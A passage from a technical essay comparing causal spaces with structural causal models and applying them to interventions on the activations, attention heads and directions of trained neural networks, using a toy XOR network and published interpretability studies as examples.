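|---|---|---|
| Share who receive the drug | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Recovery rate with the drug | 1/2 | 1 |
| Recovery rate without the drug | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Three quarters of the treated patients are severe cases, so their overall recovery rate is 3/4 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1 = 5/8. The untreated patients recover at the same rate, 1/4 · 1/4 + 3/4 · 3/4 = 5/8, so the drug looks useless. Let U be treatment and V be severity at admission, which treatment cannot change. If the rates in the table would stay the same when someone else assigned the drug, we can average them over all the clinic's patients. Treating everyone would then give a recovery rate of 3/4, and treating nobody would give 1/2.

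That "if" is a causal assumption, and we cannot confirm it from the clinic's records. The method also needs every relevant combination of U and V to occur, which is a serious problem in a deterministic network. To predict the effect of forcing h2 to 0 in the XOR network, we might average over h1, which h2 does not affect. But we would need to know y when h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, and the undisturbed network never produces that pair, so we cannot learn this value by observing it.

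### Soft interventions and the case U = T

In a footnote, Park and colleagues claim that arbitrary choices of Q and L "would allow us to obtain any 'soft intervention'". A soft intervention on an SCM replaces a variable's structural equation with a different one, which may still depend on the variable's parents. Changing the bias of h2 from −1 to 0 is an example. On the network's usual inputs, h2 then equals x1 + x2, the same as h1, so y = h1 − 2·h1 = −h1. The output is 0, −1 or −2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

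The natural choice of U = {h2} cannot produce this result, because nothing outside U affects U after an intervention, and here h2 must still depend on the input bits. Even if we draw h2 from the right distribution, which is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the draw is independent of the inputs. With probability 1/16, we then get h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, which gives an output of 2 that the modified network never produces.

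The choice U = {x1, x2, h2} does work. Q keeps the bits fair and sets h2 to their sum, L describes how h2 responds to each bit, and the original kernels supply h1 and y. But L has eight kernels, six of which the axioms leave open, and the modeller has to restate how the input bits behave even though nothing about them has changed. In a deeper network, U would have to include everything that affects the modified unit, all the way back to the input. Including only the unit's direct parents would cut those parents off from their own inputs. (The same issue arises with steering, which adds to an activation instead of replacing it.)

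U may need to include more quantities because of correlations. Suppose a and b are correlated but neither affects the other, a affects c, and the modeller wants to change how c responds to a. U must contain a and c. But intervening on only a and c leaves b with its ordinary law, so a and b are independent under the new measure. The modeller can restore their correlation only by adding b to U.

Park and colleagues' footnote is still correct, since a modeller can always enlarge U until it equals T, the set of all coordinates. K_T is a point mass at the forced outcome, so the two formulas become

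P^do(T,Q)(A) = Q(A)

K_S^do(T,Q,L)(ω, A) = L_S(ω, A)

An intervention on all of T produces a causal space that depends only on the modeller's choice of Q and L, not on the original space. Such an intervention can turn any causal space into any other with the same outcomes and events. For example, it could turn the XOR network into one that computes a different function, or into a system in which the output determines the inputs. Saying that an intervention can produce some behaviour is therefore uninformative unless one also says which coordinates it acts on.

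The larger U is, the less of the original mechanism remains in use, because the new kernels are computed only from original kernels K_{S∪U}, and S∪U always contains U. Of the XOR network's 32 kernels, an intervention on {h2} uses the 16 whose sets contain h2, and an intervention on {x1, x2, h2} uses 4. An intervention on T uses only K_T, which is the same in every causal space with these coordinates.

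## Causal spaces compared with structural causal models

Unlike an SCM, a causal space is defined without a rule for generating its kernels. Park and colleagues show that every acyclic SCM determines exactly one causal space. They also argue that causal spaces can represent three kinds of system that SCMs handle badly: variables that are correlated without affecting each other, variables that affect each other in a loop, and processes in continuous time. More general kinds of SCM can also handle many of these cases. Causal spaces allow some systems that no ordinary SCM can produce, though it is debatable whether those systems are worth modelling.

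### From structural equations to kernels

Take an acyclic SCM with independent noise terms, and number its variables X1, …, Xd so that parents come before their children. Park and colleagues construct its causal space as follows:

1. Each variable becomes a coordinate.
2. To find P, draw the noise and work through the structural equations in order. P is the law of the resulting list of values.
3. To find K_S(ω, ·), replace the equation of each variable in S with its constant value from ω, leave the other equations alone, and push the same noise law through the altered equations.

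Both axioms follow. If S is empty, no equation changes, so the law is still P. Otherwise, the coordinates in S equal their constants on every draw of the noise. The causal space is unique because the SCM determines every step of the construction.

In the XOR network, suppose someone forces h1 to 1. The input bits stay fair, h2 still equals 1 only when both bits are 1, and the output becomes y = 1 − 2·h2. The kernel therefore gives probability 1/4 to each of these outcomes for (x1, x2, h1, h2, y):

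- (0, 0, 1, 0, 1)
- (0, 1, 1, 0, 1)
- (1, 0, 1, 0, 1)
- (1, 1, 1, 1, −1)

The construction only requires the SCM to be uniquely solvable, meaning here that each setting of the noise determines exactly one value for each variable, whichever variables someone forces. Acyclic SCMs always have this property. The noise terms don't have to be independent, and *Counterfactual Spaces* uses the same construction for SCMs in which several equations may share a noise variable.

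### From kernels back to structural equations

We can also go in the other direction. The kernel K_{T∖{j}} forces every coordinate except j. By axiom (ii), only coordinate j remains uncertain, so this kernel amounts to a law κ_j for X_j given the values of all the other variables. In an SCM, κ_j is the law of f_j(PA_j, N_j) with the parents held at their forced values.

In the XOR network, forcing every variable except y, with h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, gives y = 1. Trying other values recovers the equation y = h1 − 2·h2 and shows that x1 and x2 make no difference to y once h1 and h2 are fixed. Forcing every variable except x1 leaves x1 equally likely to be 0 or 1.

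If X_j is random and real-valued, we can build an equation for it from κ_j. Let N_j be uniform between 0 and 1, and let f_j return the smallest value v such that X_j is at most v with probability at least N_j under κ_j. For example, if κ_j makes X_j equal to 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, f_j returns 0 when N_j is at most 0.7 and 1 when it is larger. The value of f_j always has distribution κ_j.

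If we do this for every variable, with independent noise terms, the new SCM has the same kernels as the original. To see why, suppose we force the variables in S and work through the others in order. When we reach X_j, its parents already have values, and its noise term is independent of everything settled so far. So X_j has the law κ_j at those values in both SCMs, and the two build up the same joint law one variable at a time. An acyclic SCM with independent noise and its causal space therefore carry the same information about interventions.

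But the causal space contains less information about individual runs. Let X and N be independent fair bits, and compare two equations for Y:

- Y := N
- Y := 1 if X and N differ, and 0 if they agree

Under either equation, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever value X is set to, so the kernels are identical. But changing X never changes Y under the first equation and always changes it under the second. This difference matters only for counterfactual questions, which concern how a particular run would have gone if X had been different.

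The recovery also relies on independent noise. Suppose that x1 and x2 both copy one hidden fair bit. Forcing either one leaves the other a fair bit, so κ_1 and κ_2 are the same as for two separate coin tosses. The two cases differ only in P, under which the copied bits always agree.

Park and colleagues see a philosophical difference between the frameworks, in that a structural equation describes how the rest of the system affects one variable, whereas a causal kernel describes how one part affects the whole. When noise is independent, this difference seems to be mostly one of presentation, because each structural equation corresponds to the kernel for intervening on all the other variables. The more important difference is that an SCM derives its observational and interventional distributions from the same equations, while a causal space takes them as separate inputs. All three claimed advantages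 come from this separation.

### Correlation without causation

In the United States, months with high ice cream sales also tend to have more shark attacks, although neither causes the other. Park and colleagues point out that an SCM with only these two variables cannot represent this correlation. If neither variable affects the other, the graph has no arrows, and if the noise terms are independent, the variables must be independent too.

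The usual solution is to add temperature, which leads people both to buy ice cream and to go to the beach. But the state of the economy may also affect both. A modeller who stops adding variables assumes that no other common cause exists. Park and colleagues consider using one variable to stand for all the common causes, but argue that its numerical values and equations would be meaningless.

A causal space needs only the two original coordinates, sales and attacks. Suppose sales and attacks are each high in half of all months, and both high or both low in 80% of months. Someone who observes high sales should then give high attacks a probability of 0.8. The kernel for sales can still assign high attacks a probability of 0.5, whatever level of sales someone imposes.

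However, an SCM can do the same if its noise terms can be dependent. For example, sales can equal one noise term and attacks another, with P as the joint law of the two terms. This SCM has two variables and no arrows, and its kernels are the same as those of the causal space. Park and colleagues' 2023 comparison uses what they call the "most basic form" of an SCM, with independent noise. *Counterfactual Spaces* uses a broader definition that doesn't require independence.

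Park and colleagues also cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who used an example of two factories to argue that variables can be dependent without having any common cause, even a hidden one. If she is right, correlated noise can't always be interpreted as a hidden common cause. But the mathematics doesn't require that interpretation. A joint law for the noise can include a correlation without attributing it to a cause, as P does in a causal space.

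### Supply, price and cycles

Park and colleagues illustrate cycles with a rice market, where the amount of rice affects the price and the price affects how much farmers grow. If the government buys or releases rice to hold the supply at 3 million tonnes, the price per kilogram has a normal distribution with mean 4,500 won and standard deviation 500. If the government instead fixes the price at 6,000 won, the supply has mean 4 million tonnes and standard deviation 0.5 million. A causal space can contain the kernels for both interventions.

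Cycles can cause problems in an SCM because the equations may have no solution, or several. For two bits a and b, the equations a := b and b := 1 − a have no solution. The equations a := b and b := a have two, since the bits can both be 0 or both be 1. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré, Peters and Mooij, 2021) studies when cyclic equations have a solution and when it is unique. Park and colleagues describe the conditions for uniqueness as stringent and hard to verify.

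For the rice market, though, it is easy to find equations that work. Let r be the supply in millions of tonnes and p the price in thousands of won:

r := 1 + p/2 + N_r

p := 7.5 − r + N_p

Let both noise terms be independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Setting r to 3 gives p a mean of 4.5, and setting p to 6 gives r a mean of 4, as in Park and colleagues' example. If nobody intervenes, each setting of the noise gives exactly one solution:

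r = 19/6 + (2·N_r + N_p)/3

p = 13/3 + (2·N_p − 2·N_r)/3

The average supply is then about 3.17 million tonnes and the average price about 4,333 won. The correlation between supply and price is about −0.32, which fits Park and colleagues' description of a market where more rice goes with lower prices.

The SCM calculates how the market behaves without intervention, whereas a modeller using a causal space has to supply this behaviour as P. The modeller could combine the same two kernels with an average price of 10,000 won without violating the axioms. Similarly, the contradictory equations a := b and b := 1 − a give well-defined results when someone forces either bit, and a causal space can combine those results with any P. A causal space always has a unique observational distribution, as Park and colleagues correctly say, but this is because the modeller has to provide one.

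That can still be useful, because an economist might have good data on both the ordinary market and the effects of past interventions without knowing the equations behind them. *Counterfactual Spaces* points out that SCMs normally assume that the variables in the model do not affect the noise. In a market, this assumption is doubtful because the model will leave out some quantities that both influence supply and demand and respond to them.

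### Brownian motion and continuous time

The third example is Brownian motion, a random path that Park and colleagues use to contrast forcing a value with observing it. The path starts at 0, and its change between times s and t is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance t − s. If someone forces the path to the value x at time s, its value at a later time t is normally distributed with mean x and variance t − s.

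Without intervention, the value at time 1/2 has variance 1/2. Forcing the path to 0 at time 1 leaves that variance unchanged, while observing that the path is at 0 at time 1 reduces it to 1/4.

Park and colleagues call a causal mechanism "time-respecting" if later coordinates have no causal effect on earlier ones. They prove that a time-respecting mechanism remains so after any hard intervention.

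An ordinary SCM cannot represent this process, because its equations require each variable to have parents. The path's value at time 0.9 affects its value at time 1, but not once an intervention sets the value at time 0.95. Setting the value at 0.99 likewise removes the effect of the value at 0.95. There is another instant between any earlier time and time 1, so no earlier time can be a parent of time 1.

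*Causal Modeling with Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) introduces generalised structural equation models, which avoid this problem. These models keep the noise but specify the outcomes of each intervention directly, so they don't need an equation for each variable. Park and colleagues acknowledge that causal spaces share some of this philosophy.

Brownian motion is easy to describe in this way. Let the noise be an entire undisturbed path w. If someone forces the value x at time s, the new path is

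- w(t) at times t before s
- x + w(t) − w(s) from time s onwards

The difference w(t) − w(s) has mean 0 and variance t − s, so this rule gives the kernels described above. If someone forces the path at several times, it restarts from the forced value at each of those times. The rule also specifies how each path would change, which the causal space does not.

Ordinary SCMs are therefore limited in how they handle continuous time, but some other models that separate noise from the response to an intervention are not. This limitation matters little for a network with a finite number of layers, which computes in discrete steps.

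### Probabilities that no uniquely solvable SCM allows

Suppose that X and Y are bits and that P gives "X = 1 and Y = 1" a probability of 0.9. Let the kernel for X give Y = 1 a probability of only 0.1 when someone forces X to 1. Both axioms hold, so this is part of a valid causal space, but it is very strange because X and Y are both 1 in 90% of undisturbed runs. If setting X to the value it already had made no difference to those runs, Y would equal 1 at least 90% of the time when someone forces X to 1.

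No uniquely solvable SCM can behave like this. Take any setting of the noise that gives X = x and Y = y, and replace the equation for X with the constant x. The old list of values still satisfies all the equations, because X still equals x and the other equations have not changed. The altered equations have only one solution, so it must be this one, and Y still equals y. Hence every noise setting that gives X = x and Y = y also gives Y = y after someone forces X to x. Taking probabilities,

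P(X = x, Y = y) ≤ K_X(x, {Y = y})

The argument works even if the noise terms are dependent or the equations contain a cycle. It relies on unit-level consistency, which means that forcing a variable to the value it already has on a particular run changes nothing else on that run.

The XOR network satisfies the inequality with nothing to spare: for h2 = 0 and y = 1, both sides equal 1/2.

The same argument applies when someone is already forcing other variables, so it also rules out the earlier three-bit example, in which forcing b to the value it would have taken anyway changes c.

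One could defend such causal spaces on the grounds that forcing a variable can do more than set its value. A student who chooses to attend a class may learn more than one who has to be there. An SCM can represent this by adding a variable for whether the student had a choice. Forcing attendance then changes both attendance and choice, so we no longer have reason to expect the inequality to hold for attendance alone. This model seems better because it represents what else the intervention changed.

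*Counterfactual Spaces* gives an example of forcing a value that has already been observed. A student attends a revision class and passes an exam, and we ask how likely the same student is to pass the same exam in a second world. If the student is free to choose whether to attend in that world, the probability is 0.38/0.43, or about 0.88. If someone makes the student attend, it is 0.39/0.43, or about 0.91. In a standard SCM, both probabilities would be 1, because the two worlds share all their noise and the student would attend and pass again.

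This example still satisfies the inequality. Attending and passing occur together with probability 0.43, which is lower than the 0.64 probability of passing when a student is forced to attend. The student's result can differ between the two worlds because the worlds share only some of their randomness. One can therefore relax the SCM assumption about shared noise without accepting a causal space like the one with 0.9 and 0.1.

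Some versions of the potential outcomes framework assume unit-level consistency, meaning that the observed outcome equals the potential outcome for the treatment received. Park and colleagues' version makes this assumption, which leads to the same inequality. *Counterfactual Spaces* uses a more general definition, based on Ibeling and Icard's *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023), that assigns separate functions to observed variables and potential outcomes. The definition as stated in *Counterfactual Spaces* does not require these functions to agree.

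Some methods for studying networks also depend on consistency. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) look for interventions that distinguish between SCMs that agree on the observed data. Their method assigns no penalty to setting variables to their observed values, but doing so reveals nothing because all the candidate models predict no change. Without consistency, this intervention could be informative.

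The results of Khanzadeh and colleagues also show how much freedom SCMs already allow. Models can agree on every observation and still differ under intervention, because an intervention can create inputs that never occur otherwise. The researchers trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of coloured digits in which the ink's hue varied with the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind, but when the researchers edited individual digits, the classifiers' predictions differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits.

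For a continuous variable, the inequality imposes no restriction at all. If every exact value of X has probability zero, the left-hand side is always zero. In fact, an acyclic SCM can combine any P for two such variables with any kernel for X. To construct it, let N_X and N_Y have the joint law P, and use the equations

X := N_X

Y := N_Y if X = N_X, and g(X, M) otherwise

where M is independent noise and g(x, M) has the law that the kernel assigns to Y when someone forces X to x. Without intervention, X always equals N_X, so the pair has law P. Forcing X to x almost never reproduces N_X, so Y then follows the kernel. This SCM is contrived, since on each run Y responds differently at exactly one value of X. But it shows that consistency on individual runs may leave no trace in the probabilities. The output of a ReLU is often a mixed case, because it can equal exactly 0 with positive probability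 and vary continuously above 0.

### Composition on single runs and in distributions

Galles and Pearl proposed "composition" as an axiom for SCMs. Under this axiom, if forcing the variables in S would give the variables in R certain values on a particular run, then forcing R to those values as well would change nothing. Unit-level consistency is the case in which S is empty.

Park and colleagues translate composition into a statement about probability measures. They compare an intervention on S with an intervention on both S and R that draws the values of S and R from their joint distribution after the first intervention. This version of composition requires the two interventions to produce the same measure, but Park and colleagues give a simple SCM in which the measures differ.

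The XOR network is another counterexample to composition for measures, because replacing h2 with a random draw from its usual distribution changes the distribution of y. The network still satisfies composition on single runs, because replacing h2 with the value it already has on a run changes nothing.

The failure of Park and colleagues' version is therefore normal, even in a well-behaved SCM. This doesn't account for the example with 0.9 and 0.1, which conflicts with composition on single runs. The axioms of causal spaces cannot express composition on single runs directly, because they refer only to probabilities, not to individual runs.

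The same distinction affects Galles and Pearl's axiom of "reversibility". Suppose that, on a single run, forcing the rice supply to r would make the price p, and forcing the price to p would make the supply r. Reversibility then implies that the supply is r and the price is p without intervention. Park and colleagues' version of the axiom for measures does not hold in the rice market.

It also fails in the SCM given above for that market, although each noise setting has only one solution. Suppose someone draws the supply from a normal distribution with mean 19/6 and variance 5/12. The price then has mean 13/3 and variance 2/3. Drawing the price independently from that distribution again gives the supply a mean of 19/6 and a variance of 5/12. But without intervention, the variance of the supply is 5/36.

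### Size, interpretation and identification

An SCM with n variables has n structural equations, whereas its causal space has 2^n kernels. Ten variables give 1,024 kernels, and twenty give more than a million. For a single layer of 4,096 units, the number of kernels has 1,234 digits. Nobody could list them all, but anyone with the structural equations can calculate any particular kernel.

The equations can also take many numbers to specify. Suppose that n binary variables have a known order and independent noise, and that each may depend on all the earlier ones. The first variable needs one probability, the second needs two, the third needs four, and so on, for a total of 2^n − 1. Ten variables need 1,023 numbers, compared with 989,527 for an unrestricted causal space. If no variable has more than two parents, each needs at most four numbers, so 40 are enough. These savings come from assumptions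 about the system that rule out most causal spaces.

They also let us learn about interventions from observations. The 1,023 numbers for ten variables are exactly as many as it takes to specify P. If the order is known, the noise is independent and every combination of values has positive probability, then P determines all the kernels. In that case, a variable has the same distribution whether its predecessors are forced to certain values or observed to have them. In an unrestricted causal space, P does not determine all the kernels.

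Park and colleagues accept both disadvantages. They write that causal spaces "cannot compete in terms of interpretability" and expect existing frameworks to be much more useful in most situations that suit those frameworks. They also say existing frameworks are better at expressing the assumptions needed to identify causal effects from observational data. They defend causal spaces by comparing them to measure-theoretic probability, which they say has value as a foundation even though it isn't useful for practitioners in applied statistics.

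In their 2025 slides, Park and colleagues call SCMs and potential outcomes "valuable tools to specify a causal space". *Counterfactual Spaces* similarly compares existing frameworks to parametric distributions, which describe a whole probability law with a few numbers. On this view, the frameworks compete less with causal spaces, because a modeller can write down structural equations and use the causal space for general results about the interventions those equations imply.

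## Encoding the layers and activations of a trained network

The closest published work to a causal space for a trained network is an appendix to *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*. It treats the prompt and output of a language model with frozen weights as two sequences of tokens. The construction consists of a probability distribution over prompts and one kernel that maps each prompt to a distribution over output texts. Causal questions concern events such as "the output is about politics", which no single token determines. The example does not include layers, attention heads or activations, and it covers only interventions that set the whole prompt. To set part of a prompt, a modeller would have to decide what happens to the rest.

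Other researchers use this kind of mathematics to train networks. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) uses interventional kernels for data in which the label causes the observations, as a disease causes symptoms. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, extend that method to data whose causal structure is unknown, such as patient records from several hospitals. Their causal spaces describe how the data arise in different environments, and the trained network is only a function they apply to the data.

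None of these papers models a network's internal computation. Interpretability researchers normally do this with structural models without noise. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026), for example, treats a network's circuits (the parts that drive a behaviour) and its internal representations as deterministic causal models. The construction below also starts from deterministic causal models, adds a probability distribution for the input, and follows from Park and colleagues' definitions.

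### From weights to kernels

Let a1, …, an be the components of a network with fixed weights, listed in the order the network computes them and ending with the output. Each aj is a function gj of the input x and the earlier components. Let μ be a probability distribution on inputs, such as that of a random draw from a dataset.

1. The coordinates are x and a1, …, an.
2. To find P, draw x from μ and run the network. P is the law of the resulting list of values.
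3. To find K_S(ω, ·), take x from ω if S contains it, and otherwise draw it from μ. Then go through the components in order, using the value in ω for each component in S and the function gj for every other. K_S(ω, ·) is the law of the resulting list.

This is the construction for SCMs with the input as the only noise, so both axioms hold. The functions gj must be measurable, which is true of the usual network operations, such as matrix multiplication and ReLU. Unit-level consistency holds too.

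In most applications of causal spaces, the modeller must guess the kernels or estimate them from experiments. In a trained network, the weights are known, so the modeller can compute the effect of forcing any activation to any value on a given input. The only approximation comes from averaging over a large set of inputs.

### Whole layers and parts of layers

In the XOR network, the pair {h1, h2} is a source of events about y, while {h2} is not. The pair is a source because the network computes y only from h1 and h2. In general, if a network computes its output only from the components in L, so that y = g(a_L), then the output is the same whether someone forces those components to given values or observes them at those values. L is therefore a source of every event about y. It need not be a source of events about the input, and {h1, h2} is not.

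Part of a layer behaves differently, as the values of h1 show.

| Value of h1 | Output after observing it | Output after forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 with probability 3/4, −2 with probability 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 with probability 3/4, −1 with probability 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 with probability 3/4, 0 with probability 1/4 |

Both hidden units depend on the same two bits, so observing h1 = 2 implies that h2 = 1. Forcing h1 to 2 leaves h2 at 0 on three quarters of runs, and whether the output is then correct has little to do with how the network normally operates. If the two units were independent, as they would be if h1 copied x1 and h2 copied x2, each would be a source of y on its own. The units of a layer in a trained network usually share their inputs, so they are usually not independent.

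In a transformer, the rule applies to the residual stream after a given layer, provided that we include every token position. Later layers read only the stream, so the whole stream is a source of the output. The stream at one position is generally not a source, because attention heads in later layers also read other positions. The output of a single layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately, is generally not a source either, because the residual stream carries the results of earlier layers past the MLP.

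The pair (h1, h2) = (0, 1) never occurs when the network runs normally. The kernel that forces these values gives y = 0 − 2 = −2 with certainty, while the conditional probability of y given this pair is undefined. {h1, h2} is still a source, because the definition ignores values with total probability zero. Data from the undisturbed network cannot determine the output at (0, 1), because the network produces only three pairs of hidden values, and the formulas y = h1 − 2·h2 and y = h1·(2 − h1) both give the correct output for all three. At (0, 1), the first gives −2 and the second gives 0. Someone who knew from the network's design that the output layer was linear could rule out the second formula.

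### Why the kernels depend on the dataset

Nothing inside the network affects the input. A kernel that leaves the input free is therefore an average of kernels that force it:

K_S(ω, A) = ∫ μ(du) K_{S∪{x}}((u, ω_S), A), if S does not contain x

Here u is a value of the input. The weights alone determine the kernels on the right, but the kernel on the left also depends on μ, so in general it isn't a property of the trained network alone.

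Suppose each bit of the XOR network's input is 1 with probability p, independently of the other. Forcing h2 to 0 makes the output wrong only when both bits are 1, which has probability p².

| p | Probability of y = 1 after forcing h2 = 0 | Probability of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

A researcher who correctly measured the same weights would conclude that h2 hardly matters if the test inputs were mostly zeros, but that it is essential if they were mostly ones.

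Of the XOR network's 32 kernels, 16 leave y free. In 7 of these, the forced values include both input bits or both hidden units, so they determine y for every dataset. In the other 9, the distribution of y depends on μ.

Changing the dataset is an intervention on the input. If we place a new law μ′ on x, Park and colleagues' formulas turn the causal space for μ into the one for μ′. This requires no further choices when the whole input is a single coordinate. When each bit or token has its own coordinate and the new dataset makes them correlated, the modeller must also choose an internal mechanism for the input, which specifies how forcing one bit or token affects the others. It is simpler to keep the input as one coordinate unless a question concerns part of it.

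Interpretability research usually studies a model on a fixed dataset, although its conclusions are often phrased as if they applied to the model on any input. Sun and Toneva make the restriction explicit by calling the set of inputs under study a task. One of their tasks consists of sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". A causal space for this task would show how a model's attention heads behave on such sentences, but not on computer code.

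Another of Sun and Toneva's experiments suggests that this matters. They compared the internal representations that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, uses to predict different kinds of token with those it uses to identify parts of speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity averaged 0.48 over all tokens. It was significantly higher for punctuation that ends a sentence and for closing brackets and quotation marks, but not for articles or prepositions. This fits the idea that one set of weights can work differently on different inputs, but the evidence is indirect because the score compares representations, not the effects of interventions.

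### Leaving out the rest of the network

A researcher may care about only a few components, such as two attention heads and the output. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* defines a marginal causal space for such cases. We choose which coordinates to keep and restrict P to events about them. We restrict each kernel K_S in the same way, using only those where S contains only kept coordinates. The axioms still hold, so any subset of a network's components forms a causal space.

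If we keep only h1 and h2 from the XOR network, setting the value of either unit doesn't change the distribution of the other. The units are correlated because both depend on the inputs we left out, but neither affects the other, as with ice cream sales and shark attacks.

For attention heads, the shared cause is the text, and nobody has a good probability model of text. A researcher can describe two heads with a causal space without such a model, by running the network on a sample of texts, with and without forcing the heads, and recording the results. An SCM with dependent noise doesn't need one either, since it can treat the text as noise that several equations share.

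Leaving a component out of the causal space is different from ablating it. The component still runs in the network, and the kernels for the remaining coordinates include its influence. For instance, if we keep only x1, x2 and y, the smaller space still computes XOR, though it contains no hidden units.

The smaller space loses some information. Forcing a set of coordinates on its own changes an event's probability by the same amount in both spaces, provided we keep the coordinates in the set and those the event concerns. But *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* notes that an effect can disappear if it depends on forcing a coordinate we have dropped. For example, if we keep only x1 and y, forcing x1 leaves y at even odds, and we can no longer force x2 as well, so x1 seems to have no effect on the output. Dropping the input also ties the space to its original dataset, since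 we can no longer place a new law on x.

### Neurons, heads or layers

The construction works for any list of components that the network computes in order, so the modeller has to choose one. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP. Treating each head and each MLP as a coordinate gives 144 + 12 = 156 coordinates, not counting the input and output, and therefore 2^156 kernels, or about 9 × 10^46.

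GPT-2's mechanism is also time-respecting if we use the layer number in place of time, and it remains so after any hard intervention on the heads and MLPs.

Grouping activations into larger coordinates gives a simpler space that can represent fewer interventions. If we merge h1 and h2 into a single coordinate whose values are pairs, the XOR network has 4 coordinates and 16 kernels, all of which are also kernels of the original space. The merged space can describe forcing the entire hidden layer, but it has no kernel for forcing h2 while h1 responds to the input. Similarly, a space for GPT-2 whose coordinates are whole layers could not distinguish the effects of individual heads in the same layer.

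Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied one computation at more than one of these levels. They asked Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Their results suggest that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Before the MLP in layer 18, they could change which month the model started from with over 95% accuracy by overwriting parts of the residual stream at the last token. Immediately after that MLP, the accuracy fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already begun to combine the month with the number.

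An analysis of whole components could show only that this MLP matters. Feucht and colleagues then identified 28 neurons (internal units) in the MLP, about 0.2% of its total, which fall into groups that compute different aspects of the sum. A causal space needs separate coordinates for neurons to express this second finding, but it need not include every neuron in the MLP. The marginal space for the 28 neurons and the output has 2^29 kernels, about 537 million.

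We must also choose whether to give each token position its own coordinate. The count of 156 treats a head's results at all positions as one coordinate. With separate coordinates, a 20-token prompt gives 3,120. Prompts of different lengths cause a problem because a product space must allow every combination of values. We could set a head's output to a list of 20 vectors on a 15-token prompt, and the network's code doesn't define what happens next. The easiest solution is to fix the prompt length, for example by padding shorter prompts.

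There is probably no single correct level of computational abstraction. Sun and Toneva argue that any interpretation of a network depends on a chosen level, and that defining equivalent algorithms without one leads to pathological results. They also cite evidence that larger models use more components to carry out the same algorithm. Two networks could therefore work in the same way even if their coordinates can't be matched one to one.

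### Networks that contain a loop

An ordinary network computes its layers in order, so no component affects itself. Deep equilibrium networks are an exception because they have a single layer whose output is also part of its input. The software searches for values that the layer leaves unchanged.

Suppose a network has two internal values, a := x + b/2 and b := a/2. The only solution is a = 4x/3 and b = 2x/3, so if x is 3, then a is 4 and b is 2. Forcing b to 0 changes a to 3, and forcing a to 0 changes b to 0, so each value affects the other. Both a causal space and an SCM with cycles can represent this directly, because the equations have exactly one solution no matter which values are forced.

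The equations a := x + b and b := a have no solution unless x is 0. The axioms would still let us choose a P, as they do for any contradictory equations, but that P would not describe anything the network does. A real program would stop after some fixed number of steps, and we could model those steps as the layers of an ordinary network.

With that alternative, we must also decide what it means to force b. In the first example, if the program overwrites b with 0 at one step and then continues, the loop gradually returns to a = 4 and b = 2. Holding b at 0 throughout changes a to 3. The value of b at one step and its value at equilibrium are therefore different coordinates.

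### Directions that cut across the units

So far, each coordinate has been a number, or a group of numbers, that the network stores separately. But interpretability researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The concept's value is then a weighted sum of many units' activations, and changing it means changing all of them a little.

We can use directions as coordinates by rotating the axes. In the XOR network, let s = h1 + h2 and d = h1 − h2. Apart from scale, these are the hidden layer's coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. The output becomes y = (3d − s)/2, and without intervention the network behaves as before. Forcing both s and d is the same as forcing both h1 and h2.

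Forcing only one of s and d is an intervention new to the rotated space. If we force d to 0 and let the network compute s as usual, s is 0, 1 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and y is 0, −1/2 or −3/2. None of the 32 kernels for the original coordinates gives y this distribution. Drawing both h1 and h2 at random from a suitable distribution could reproduce it, but y would then be independent of the input bits, whereas forcing d to 0 makes y equal −3/2 exactly when both bits are 1. The two choices of axes therefore give different causal spaces for the same weights and dataset.

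Feucht and colleagues use a rotation of this kind. They search for a small set of perpendicular directions in Llama's residual stream that carry a given piece of information, such as the starting month. They then overwrite the activation along these directions and leave everything perpendicular to them unchanged. For months, the best subspace had 8 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. We can describe the experiment with a causal space that has the 8-dimensional part as one coordinate and the remaining 4,088-dimensional part as another. A space with one coordinate for each of the 4,096 stored numbers has no kernel for this intervention unless the directions line up with the axes.

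The directions don't have to be perpendicular. Feucht and colleagues also trained linear probes, whose readings are weighted sums of the residual stream's coordinates. A pair of probes with period 10 tracks the last digit of the model's sum, and a pair with period 5 tracks its remainder after division by 5. If the probes' directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, an experimenter can set the readings to any values, including those for a last digit of 7 and a remainder of 4, which no whole number has together. A product space allows this, just as it allows h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.

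When the probes' directions are not perpendicular, adding a multiple of one probe's direction, as Feucht and colleagues do to change the model's answers, can also change the other probes' readings. To force one reading and keep the others fixed, we would need to add a different vector. The causal space for these coordinates describes the effect of adding that vector.

### More features than dimensions

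The approach fails when there are more directions than dimensions. For example, three unit vectors e1, e2 and e3 that lie 120 degrees apart in a plane add up to zero. The projections of any vector onto them, a1, a2 and a3, must therefore also add up to zero, so if a1 and a2 are both 1, a3 is −2. A product space with these three coordinates would include the outcome (1, 1, 1), and axiom (ii) would require a kernel that produces it, but no vector has these projections. As with the faces of a die, forcing some of the values changes another by arithmetic alone.

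We could drop a3 and keep the other two as coordinates, but the choice would affect the results. Suppose the activation is the zero vector and we want to set a1 to 1.

| Method | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
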